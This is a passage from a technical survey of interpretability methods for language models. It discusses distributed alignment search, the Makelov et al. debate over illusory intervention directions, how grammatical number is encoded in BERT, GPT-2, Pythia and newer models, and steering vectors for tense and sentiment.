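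Selectivity also measures something different for DAS than for the other methods. A probe or a difference in means depends only on the two classes of sentences, so it gives the same direction for the control task, and its control score measures a side effect of that direction. DAS learns a new direction for the control task, with "dog" and "give" as its targets. Its control score measures how well DAS can do when there is no feature to find, so a high score doesn't prove that the direction it learned for "he" and "she" is spurious.

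The scores for single tasks are more informative. On "ever" after a negated subject, DAS has an effect of 14.01 and a selectivity of 0.73, so at the positions where it did best, it must have moved "dog" and "give" by at least 13.28, almost as far as the real words. On subject-verb number with a prepositional phrase, its effect is 4.93 and its selectivity 3.58, so most of the effect is specific to the task. The contrast may arise because "No" and "The" are different words with very different vectors, which gives DAS a long d to redirect, whereas the vectors for "guard" and "guards" probably differ much less.

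### Models with nothing to find

DAS also had an effect in untrained Pythia models. An untrained network turns different words into different vectors, and its later layers respond to some directions more than others, if only by chance. So it has both a d and a w, and DAS can combine them. A direction that pushed every sentence towards the same word would not explain the result, because CausalGym tests each pair both ways and a constant push would cancel out.

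A trained model can also lack the feature. On one of the "ever" tasks, the smallest Pythia model gives the right word the higher probability only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A full swap changes its log-odds by only 0.10, as one would expect if the model does not use the negation, whereas DAS changes them by 5.50.

Wu and colleagues tried to tell such accidents apart from real mechanisms by testing whether a result carries over to new inputs. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The model had to answer "yes" if a price lay between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. They searched for a feature recording whether the price was above the lower limit, using their extension of DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap. At the best layer and position, swapping this feature produced the expected answer 90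 per cent of the time.

They then fitted the swap on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The success rate stayed at about 95 per cent. For swaps of both limits at once, the success rate fell from 86 to 83 per cent when the answers were changed to "True" and "False". These swaps did equally well when irrelevant text preceded the instruction.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues searched a Llama model with random weights. The best swap matched the expected answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the more common answer. They also found a swap that made this model produce "dog" and "give", but the success rate fell to zero on every test with changed inputs or instructions. The same happened in a second model with different random weights.

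If a swap also works on new inputs, that is good evidence that it acts on something systematic. But the swaps in Alpaca used 5 to 10 per cent of the activation vector's dimensions (about 200 to 400), so the result is weak evidence about single directions. Changing the activation along a direction can also work on new sentences even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### A direction made of two parts

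Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how an intervention can succeed along a direction the model does not use. A one-dimensional swap changes the output if the coordinate along the direction differs between base and source, and if later layers respond to changes in that coordinate. Two unrelated components of the direction can each meet one of these conditions. The first, which they call disconnected, varies with the feature but does not affect the output. The second, which they call dormant, can affect the output but hardly varies across real inputs.

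Their toy network takes a number x and returns it unchanged. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first hidden number is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Several swaps have the following effects.

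| Direction of the swap | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Full swap | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping the first or second entry alone has no effect, but swapping along their diagonal works perfectly. The source has a larger coordinate along the diagonal because of its first entry, and matching that coordinate changes both entries of the base. The second entry becomes 2, a value that no input to the network produces there, and this adds 4 to the output.

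Makelov and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly dormant component, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant components has the strongest effect. If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected component, the activation moves along the dormant one in proportion to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. This is the earlier formula with d and w perpendicular.

The toy network can also reproduce the DAS excess. The diagonal returns exactly 5, but searching for the direction that maximizes the output would give about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between d and w. The output would then be 9.3, a change of 8.3 compared with 4 for the full swap. This direction mixes the entry that the network uses with the two unused entries.

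### Two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) record at the last token whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. The order of the names is therefore a binary feature with a known location.

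Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at the last token of the sentence, once in the residual stream after layer 8, which the later heads read, and once inside that layer's MLP, which according to the earlier analysis contributes almost nothing to the task. An MLP expands its input into a longer hidden vector and then shrinks the result with a matrix. In GPT-2 Small this matrix maps 3,072 hidden entries to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

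They also tried the connected part of each direction, which remains after removing the disconnected component. In the residual stream, where no direction was disconnected from all later heads, they counted a direction as connected if the three most important name-copying heads could read it. The shift in the table is the share of the log-odds in favour of the right name that the swap removes. At 100 per cent, the two names are equally likely on average, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

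| What is swapped | Shift | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Intervening on one direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, although replacing the entire hidden vector slightly increases that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording, so the direction generalises even though it fails the other checks.

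The residual stream direction also has a larger effect than the full swap (140.7 per cent against 123.6), but Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine. It keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. It is also close to the direction to which the three name-copying heads respond most strongly, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues computed that second direction without using the model's final output. A larger effect than the full swap is therefore a reason to suspect a direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction is spurious.

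In a further test, they computed swaps in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting changes to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. They concluded that the effect comes from the MLP's position between the heads that write the feature and the heads that read it, and that any MLP in that position is likely to contain such a direction, whatever it computes.

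They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Replacing the activation along one direction in an MLP with its value from "The Colosseum is in" could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they swapped only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output, and swapping the MLP's whole hidden vector had almost no effect. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

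### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the MLP direction reflects how the network's representations are arranged, and that a good method should be able to find it. The group includes the developers of DAS and two of the three people behind CausalGym.

Their main technical objection is that a direction everyone accepts also fails the test with connected parts. In the toy network, the third entry carries the signal, and its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). With the connected part alone, a swap from 1 to 5 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full change.

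That figure depends on the length of the connected part, which is only 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the code of Makelov and colleagues rescales such parts to length one. They write that this makes the problem worse, but with rescaling the swap formula gives an output of 5, so the third entry passes. The diagonal passes too, because the toy network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same connected part after rescaling. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The GPT-2 result is more informative because the connected space there has hundreds of dimensions.

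Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed the prediction in just 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as a null result. They point out that a shift of 50 per cent can be trivial. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of a very small preference. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one prediction, so three with effects of this size would be enough to change it.

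The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The swap only had to make the model give the source's answer, and many directions could probably do that without revealing anything about how the model recalls facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, DAS produced the expected name for 70 per cent of swaps in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent of swaps in the MLP. The two groups agree closely on the measurements and on where the feature is easiest to control, but they disagree about what it means for a model to use a direction.

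This is hard to settle partly because the division into disconnected and dormant parts depends on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues show that one can rotate the toy network's hidden vector, without changing the function the network computes, so that the diagonal becomes the entry that carries the signal and the other two new entries are disconnected and dormant. Similarly, one could describe the MLP in GPT-2 as containing two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, with the swap changing only one of them.

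Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because it would require near-perfect cancellation in many MLPs, including one with random weights. Their argument also assumes that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units, and that an explanation therefore shouldn't mix their activations freely. The result with random weights seems the best argument on either side, since a direction that appears even without training is hardly evidence of what the MLP has learned.

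The MLP experiments are a less direct warning for CausalGym, because its swaps are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS. But its score compares only two words. After the last layer, the log-odds of "are" and "is" depend on one coordinate, so every direction perpendicular to it is disconnected from this score. DAS can turn differences along those directions into movement along the direction that affects the score. It may therefore exaggerate a real mechanism when the full swap also has a large effect, and it has probably created the effect when the full swap has almost none, as with "ever" in the smallest model.

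### Checking what else the intervention changed

Another approach is to examine the altered vector before the model processes it further. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the underlying problem, which is that a stronger intervention may change the intended feature more thoroughly but may also damage other information. If other information is damaged, a different output no longer shows that the model used the feature.

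Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both effects in BERT. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced the verb with a blank, and tried to change the subject's grammatical number in the vector at the blank. The number of the noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", was supposed to stay the same. They trained separate validation probes to read both features, using sentences they had not used to fit the interventions.

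Completeness measures how closely the first validation probe's prediction after the intervention matches the intended one. If the intended prediction is a plural subject and the probe assigns it a probability of 0.9, the completeness is 0.9. Selectivity, which has a different meaning in CausalGym, measures how little the second probe's prediction changes, with 1 for no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

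The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves a vector across their decision boundaries instead of deleting their directions. The gradient method trains a small neural network as a probe and adjusts the vector until the probe predicts the other grammatical number. Its row shows the best of three versions.

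| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient method | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

BERT normally chooses the right verb form in 98.6 per cent of these sentences. With AlterRep applied, it chose the wrong form in almost all of them. The gradient methods could cause as many errors, but only at strengths above their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the other noun's number even more. A researcher who checked only the verbs would have rated the two approaches as equally successful.

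In BERT, the gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its early and middle layers, though they don't regard this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis. If Pythia is similar, a linear swap that works near the output might not work in the middle layers.

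They did not test DAS or coordinate swaps. A validation probe also has the same weakness as any other probe, since it may read information that the model doesn't use. In the toy network, a probe that averages the first and third hidden numbers reads x perfectly on real inputs. After the swap along the diagonal, the probe gives 2 although the output is 5, and this mismatch would be a good reason to doubt the diagonal. But after the swap along the third entry, it gives 3, because the unused copy of x in the first entry hasn't changed. The probe would therefore make even the direction that the network uses look incomplete.

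## Grammatical number: how many dimensions and which positions

A model may hold a second copy of a feature, which it may or may not use. An intervention on number can therefore fail because the chosen directions miss part of the feature, or because the feature is also present at tokens the researcher did not change.

The first detailed experiments on this used BERT.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

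Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues altered a feature that agreement depends on, rather than number itself, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). In "The skater the officers love is happy", "the officers love" is a relative clause describing the skater. To choose "is", a model has to recognise that the verb is outside this clause. The researchers hid the verb and changed BERT's vector at that position so that it marked the verb as inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should then predict "are", to agree with "officers".

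They found eight directions with INLP, training the probes on sentences in the past tense so that the directions would not pick up number. If c is the vector's coordinate along one of these directions, with positive values meaning "inside", the new coordinate is

c′ = 4|c| to mark the verb as inside, or c′ = −4|c| to mark it as outside.

All eight probes then classify the altered vector as intended. A vector that was already on the correct side also moves to four times its original distance from zero.

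The effects were modest. BERT normally gave the wrong verb 8 per cent of the probability it assigned to "is" and "are" together. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised this share by at most 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the share by at most 2 points, since there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the same change lowered the share by up to 16 points, and BERT switched to the right verb in up to 30 per cent of them. Random eight-dimensional subspaces had no such systematic effect. Directions found with one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

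Probes detected the clause with over 90 per cent accuracy in every layer after the embeddings, but the intervention had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. BERT may represent the clause partly non-linearly. The intervention also changed only the vector at the hidden verb, so BERT may still have got information about the clause's boundaries from other tokens.

### Erasing number at the noun and at the verb

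In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and used INLP to erase number from BERT's vector at either the subject or the hidden verb. The table shows how much each erasure reduced the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the right verb form.

| Layer | Fall after erasing at the subject (points) | Directions erased | Fall after erasing at the verb (points) | Directions erased |
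|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 32 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 70 | 1 | 26 |
| 6 | 22 | 48 | 1 | 21 |
| 7 | 9 | 52 | 0 | 44 |
| 8 | 4 | 64 | 0 | 24 |
| 9 | 0 | 39 | 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 22 | 29 | 22 |
| 11 | 0 | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| 12 | 0 | 26 | 23 | 33 |

Erasing the same number of random directions cost at most 6 points, and almost nothing above the embedding layer.

BERT needs number information at the subject in the early layers and at the verb in the last three. At layer 8, erasing it at either position does little harm. The vector at the verb contains readable number information by then, so BERT can probably do without the subject's copy. If a researcher erases the verb's copy instead, later layers can still get the information from elsewhere.

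To find out where else the number information might be, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the subject. Blocking it for the hidden verb over several layers lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while blocking it for every token lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other tokens, which hold it for a few layers.

The count of erased directions is a poor measure of how many dimensions encode grammatical number, because INLP often removes far more than it needs to. The directions also differ between nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly perpendicular. The early opposition may arise because many English words, such as "hit", are both singular nouns and plural verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the subject did not harm BERT's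 predictions, and neither did erasing the noun directions at the hidden verb. A direction that controls number at one token may therefore not control it at another.

### Reversing number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested whether reversing BERT's encoding of number also reverses the verb, using the relative-clause sentences from Ravfogel and colleagues' study. They used INLP to find k perpendicular directions b₁ to bₖ that separate singular from plural subjects, and then computed

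new vector = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ),

where λⱼ is the coordinate of the vector h along bⱼ. Each of these coordinates is multiplied by 1 − α. A strength α of 1 sets them to zero, and 2 gives a mirror image. At 5, the strongest setting they tried, each coordinate ends up four times as far from zero on the other side.

Hao and Linzen tried 2, 4 and 8 directions and strengths of 2, 3 and 5. More directions and greater strength both increased the effect, and their main results use the highest values, k = 8 and α = 5. At layer 8, BERT chose between "is" and "are" as follows.

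| Vectors changed | Correct verb | Incorrect verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Subject only | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| All tokens | 15.4% | 84.6% |

Changing all tokens makes BERT choose the wrong verb about as reliably as it normally chooses the right one. Hao and Linzen contrast this with earlier studies, including the one on relative clauses, whose largest effect they put at no more than 35 percentage points. The comparison is not quite fair, since the relative-clause study changed a different feature at a single token.

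To check for side effects, they applied the same reflection to words that are neither nouns nor verbs and so should not carry number. This did not affect BERT's perplexity on those words, a measure of how badly it predicts them. Reflecting the same words across a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied their perplexity by 52.8 on average. Such a large increase is surprising because Lasri and colleagues could delete up to 70 random directions with almost no harm. The difference may arise because a reflection at strength 5 moves each coordinate five times as far as setting it to zero does. The check also doesn't show whether other information about nouns and verbs survived. Canby and colleagues found that interventions which change a feature more completely tend to disturb other features more, so this limitation matters most at the strongest settings.

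The results also held in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points. They are good evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of number, but weaker evidence that the encoding is one-dimensional, because Hao and Linzen never tried k = 1. The success of k = 8 doesn't show that number needs eight dimensions either, because INLP chooses each direction for how well it predicts number, and its first direction may not be the one that best controls the verb.

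### When another word gives the number away

The 42.5 per cent for the subject alone is an average over two kinds of sentences that gave very different results. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" reveals the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" reveals it too. Hao and Linzen call such a word a redundant cue.

Without a redundant cue, reversing number at the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 made nearly every verb wrong. When there was a redundant cue, reversing number at the subject had no effect, even if it was also reversed at the embedded verb. Hao and Linzen conclude that a redundant cue makes BERT spread the subject's number over several positions.

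There is another explanation for the early layers. The vectors in layer 0 have not exchanged information, so number is encoded only at the words that express it. But Hao and Linzen found their directions at subjects, and in Lasri and colleagues' experiment the noun directions did not capture the number of verbs. The reflection may therefore have left the number of "admires" largely intact. This explanation is less convincing at layer 8, where reflecting all tokens along the same directions did reverse the number of most verbs. By that layer, other tokens must encode the subject's number along directions that overlap with those at the subject.

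In layers 10 to 12, even changing the representations of all tokens had no effect when the directions came from subjects. When Hao and Linzen found new directions at the main verb and applied them there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6 per cent. The earlier interventions failed because they used the wrong directions, not because the layers lacked linear structure.

Many tests of one-dimensional control leave out redundant cues. Relative clauses in CausalGym's examples use past-tense verbs, such as "that loved the actors", which have the same form for singular and plural. If the verbs were in the present tense, the two inputs in a pair would differ at both the subject and the embedded verb. A swap from singular to plural at the subject would then leave "loves" in place, still marking the singular.

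### How much information one direction holds

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) measures how much of a model's information about verb number lies along one direction. Two versions of its abstract report different quantities. One says that a one-dimensional subspace contains roughly half of the information, and the latest, from 2025, says that erasing the subspace removes most of it. The results in the latest version are consistent with both statements.

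Guerner and colleagues first measure the mutual information between the model's final vector and the number of the next verb, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about that number. They compute this from the model's own probabilities for verb forms such as "walk" and "walks", so they don't need a probe. They then use LEACE to find one direction and split each vector into its coordinate along that direction and everything else.

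Measuring the information in each part can be misleading. In an imaginary language where "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, and 70 per cent of verbs are "goes", number carries 0.88 bits of information. Even if a researcher removes the model's number direction completely, all 0.88 bits seem to remain, because the rest of the vector still reveals which verb comes next and therefore its number.

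Guerner and colleagues avoid this by breaking the correlation. They combine the number coordinate of one vector with the remainder of another randomly chosen vector, and have the model compute probabilities from the result. To measure the information in the remainder, they hold it fixed and average over many number coordinates. If the model uses only the coordinate to determine number, every remainder gives the same average probability of a singular verb, and the measured information is zero. To measure the information in the coordinate, they hold the coordinate fixed and average over remainders.

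The table shows the results for number as shares of the total information.

| Quantity | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by erasing the direction | 78% | 76% |
| Present in the direction alone | 52% | 55% |
| Left in the remainder alone | 22% | 24% |

The second and third rows add up to less than 80 per cent, so about a quarter of the information is in neither part by itself. The model's choice of verb depends on both parts together. The same number coordinate may make "walks" very likely in one context but only slightly more likely in another, and averaging over contexts obscures this difference. The direction therefore conveys half of the information without its context, but the model loses most of the information when the direction is removed.

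The subspace has one dimension by construction, because LEACE always deletes a single direction for a feature with two values. The experiments test how well this direction works. Erasing it left nearly all other information about the next word intact. Guerner and colleagues also used it to control the verb's number. They replaced the number coordinate with values from unrelated texts that called for a singular or a plural verb, and averaged the resulting predictions. On sentences from Wikipedia, both models then gave the imposed form a higher probability than the alternative almost as often as they normally do for the correct form.

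This is a harder test than swapping values within a minimal pair, because the new value comes from a different sentence and a single direction has to work for many verbs. But the test covers only the vector from which the model computes its next word, where the choice between any two words depends on one coordinate anyway.

The same method failed for grammatical gender in French, where the model chooses between forms such as "français" and "française". Erasure removed 57 per cent of the information, and the direction alone held 34 per cent. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the model, a small French version of GPT-2 trained on less data. Smaller English models also did worse on number, so the French result is only weak evidence that gender needs more dimensions.

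### One axis in newer models

In models that predict the next word, the subject's number has to reach the last token, which makes it easier to locate there. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found that in Google's Gemma 2B, one attention head is mainly responsible for moving it. The head writes the subject's number along one direction of the residual stream at the last token, and a small set of neurons in the final MLPs read it. The direction came from English sentences, but changing the activation along it also switched the number of the verbs the model predicted in Spanish.

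*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) likewise finds that languages share grammatical features in Llama-3-8B. The experiments use translated versions of CausalGym's pairs and change a single sparse-autoencoder feature at the last token.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the number subspace in six models of up to 32 billion parameters without fixing its dimension in advance. The method searches for directions along which the vectors vary a lot and which strongly affect the output, defined here as a score for "are" and "were" minus a score for "is" and "was". In every model one direction dominated. The second direction's strength, measured by its squared singular value, was at most one fortieth of the first's.

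If the later layers responded linearly along a direction w, the method would return Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Σw is parallel to the difference in means if the response matches the singular and plural labels exactly. In the real models, the method's direction was close to the difference in means, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Unlike DAS, the method does not search for the swap that pushes the output furthest, so it is less likely to find a direction that overshoots.

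The table shows what happened when Schiffman kept only this axis, removed it, or reflected the vectors along it. The score is the probability that the model favours plural verbs more strongly after a random plural subject than after a random singular one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a fully reversed preference would score 0.

| Model | Layer | Unaltered | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
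|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

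Removing the axis left scores well below 0.5, so the rest of the vector favoured the wrong verb. The likely cause is the attractor, whose number was always opposite to the subject's in these prompts. That would also explain why the models did better with the axis alone than with the whole vector. Schiffman repeated the tests on prompts where the subject and attractor varied independently in number, and the axis was still necessary and sufficient for agreement.

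For GPT-2 Large, the single dimension follows automatically because a linear map connects the chosen layer to the output. The result is more informative for the other models, which apply non-linear steps after the chosen layer, including four whole layers in Llama. Interventions at early layers had little effect in any model. Schiffman intervened at the last token, so this probably reflects which token positions held number information at those layers rather than how many dimensions it occupied.

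### Several kinds of plural

The results at the noun are less clear-cut. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs of Pythia-70M. They measured each feature's effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, so that a feature could not score well just by favouring "are".

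They found several features for plural nouns. One seemed to mark words for people, such as "children", and another marked animate nouns in general. A third, in a later layer, promoted plural verbs only when other words stood between subject and verb. A single direction at the noun might therefore work better for "children" than for "houses". Even with separate features, though, one direction could still switch the verb for every noun if the features' directions overlap or if the later layers simply add up their effects.

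Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that plural features controlled the verb better than singular ones. They suggest that the model marks plural nouns and leaves singular nouns unmarked, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If singular nouns are unmarked, a reflection around zero would hardly change them, while a coordinate swap could still make them plural.

One feature again shows that being able to control a behavior through a feature doesn't prove that the model uses the feature for that behavior. Raising it at the last token of sentences with a relative clause strongly promoted plural verbs. In unaltered sentences, however, its value followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not that of the main subject, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the main subject.

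English also makes number look simpler than it is. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares agreement across languages, points out that English marks only the third-person singular. "I" is singular but takes "speak", like "they", so a direction that selects "speaks" over "speak" represents number only among third-person subjects. Spanish verbs mark both person and number, so choosing the right form takes more than one binary feature.

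### More dimensions or more positions

Suppose two tokens each store the subject's number in one coordinate, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the later layers predict "are" if the sum is positive. For a singular subject, the sum is −2. Changing one token's coordinate to 1 raises the sum only to 0. Replacing that token's entire vector has the same effect, so changing more dimensions at that position cannot help. Changing the single coordinate at both tokens raises the sum to 2 and switches the verb to "are".

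If the two vectors were joined end to end, a single direction in the longer vector would have the same effect, because both coordinates always change together. Number is still one-dimensional in this example, but the direction extends over two tokens. In the earlier example, where the model marks "authors" and "children" in different entries, a full swap at one token works but no single direction does.

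So if a full swap fails at one token but succeeds at all tokens together, the intervention needs more positions, not more dimensions.

By the same reasoning, the weak effect of changing only the subject in BERT's middle layers is mainly due to position, since the same eight directions reversed most verbs when Hao and Linzen applied them at every position. We still don't know whether one direction per token would have been enough in BERT. The evidence for a single direction is much stronger for the last token in newer models. CausalGym's agreement scores suggest that one direction is also nearly enough at the best positions in earlier layers, but its averages don't separate the noun from the tokens that pass its number on.

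## Using one fixed direction to change generated text

Each swap described so far took its new value from another input, and researchers usually judged the result by the next word alone. With a steering vector, no other input supplies the value, so the researcher has to choose a strength as well as a direction. The researcher then adds the same vector to the model's activations as the model generates text, often at every new token. People use this method to alter the tone, style or subject of a text without changing the model's weights.

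### What the source no longer supplies

A swap moves the base's vector by an amount that depends on the two inputs, whereas adding a fixed vector moves every base by the same amount, even one that already has the target value.

Reliable steering therefore requires the step between the two values to be about the same in every context and to affect the later layers in the same way. The text must also stay fluent. CausalGym's score compares only two words, but a model generating text may produce a third, which then affects its next prediction.

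Researchers still choose the steering strength largely by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). The paper proposes first finding the largest strength at which the output does not yet degenerate, for example into the same few tokens whatever the prompt. The next step is to choose the strength below that limit that expresses the concept most while keeping the model's loss within a set threshold. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that the useful range varies with the concept, prompt, method and model, so a strength that works in one case may fail in another.

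### Tense and aspect in whole sentences

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense (past, present or future) and aspect of generated text. Aspect distinguishes "drives" from "is driving", "has driven" and "has been driving". They computed a direction for each value with a variant of LDA, then added it in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B at the latest token of every generation step. They counted a text as a success only if it contained a verb, avoided heavy repetition, and was classified as having the target value by a probe on the model's own activation vectors for the finished text.

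When the model was free to write any sentence, steering set the tense in 94 per cent of cases in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen. It set the aspect in 66 per cent of cases in Llama and 51 per cent in Qwen. Steering worked less well when the task was to repeat a sentence or put it into another tense, succeeding in 18 to 73 per cent of cases. All of these figures come from the best layer and strength found in a wide search. The best strengths were 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen, whose activation vectors are longer.

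Where the researchers added the vector also mattered. In one example, the model had to repeat "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense. Adding the vector just before the verb gave "It was snowing", but adding it at the first token of the verb changed nothing. When they added it at every step, the model wrote "It was a day" and lost the original meaning.

Steering often changed the topic of freely generated sentences as well as their tense. Without steering, Llama described a sunset over the ocean in the past tense. Steered towards the present, it generated a first-person introduction from a 25-year-old vegetarian. The direction may still represent only tense, because the most likely sentence in the present tense may be about something else. But a fixed vector that controls a grammatical feature can also change the rest of the text.

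### Sentiment in toy reviews and real ones

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text. They used template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which should continue with a word like "great". They fitted directions to the vectors at the adjectives using five methods: DAS, a linear probe, the difference in means, k-means and PCA. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

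Before steering with these directions, the researchers tested them with swaps in Pythia-1.4B. The table gives the share of predictions that changed to the opposite sentiment at each method's best layer. The toy reviews had new adjectives, and the real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences about films.

| Swap fitted on toy reviews | Toy reviews | Real reviews |
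|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

One direction thus controls the toy task completely, but only about half of the real reviews. The paired real reviews matched only in their number of tokens, so the words that carried the sentiment could be in different positions. Fitting more dimensions on the toy reviews made the result on real ones worse, probably because the extra dimensions let DAS fit the toy templates.

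Tigges and colleagues also deleted the DAS direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B. On real reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Deleting the DAS direction therefore removed about three quarters of the accuracy above chance, but the model can still get some of the sentiment from elsewhere.

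Part of the explanation is where the model stores information about sentiment. Deleting the direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, lowered accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the whole vector at each comma with the average comma vector lowered it by 19 points. The single direction therefore seems to carry nearly all the sentiment information the model uses at commas. Other directions mattered more at the adjectives and verbs of the toy reviews. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the relevant attention heads in GPT-2 Small along only the sentiment direction, 58 per cent of predictions reversed, compared with 97 per cent when they swapped all directions.

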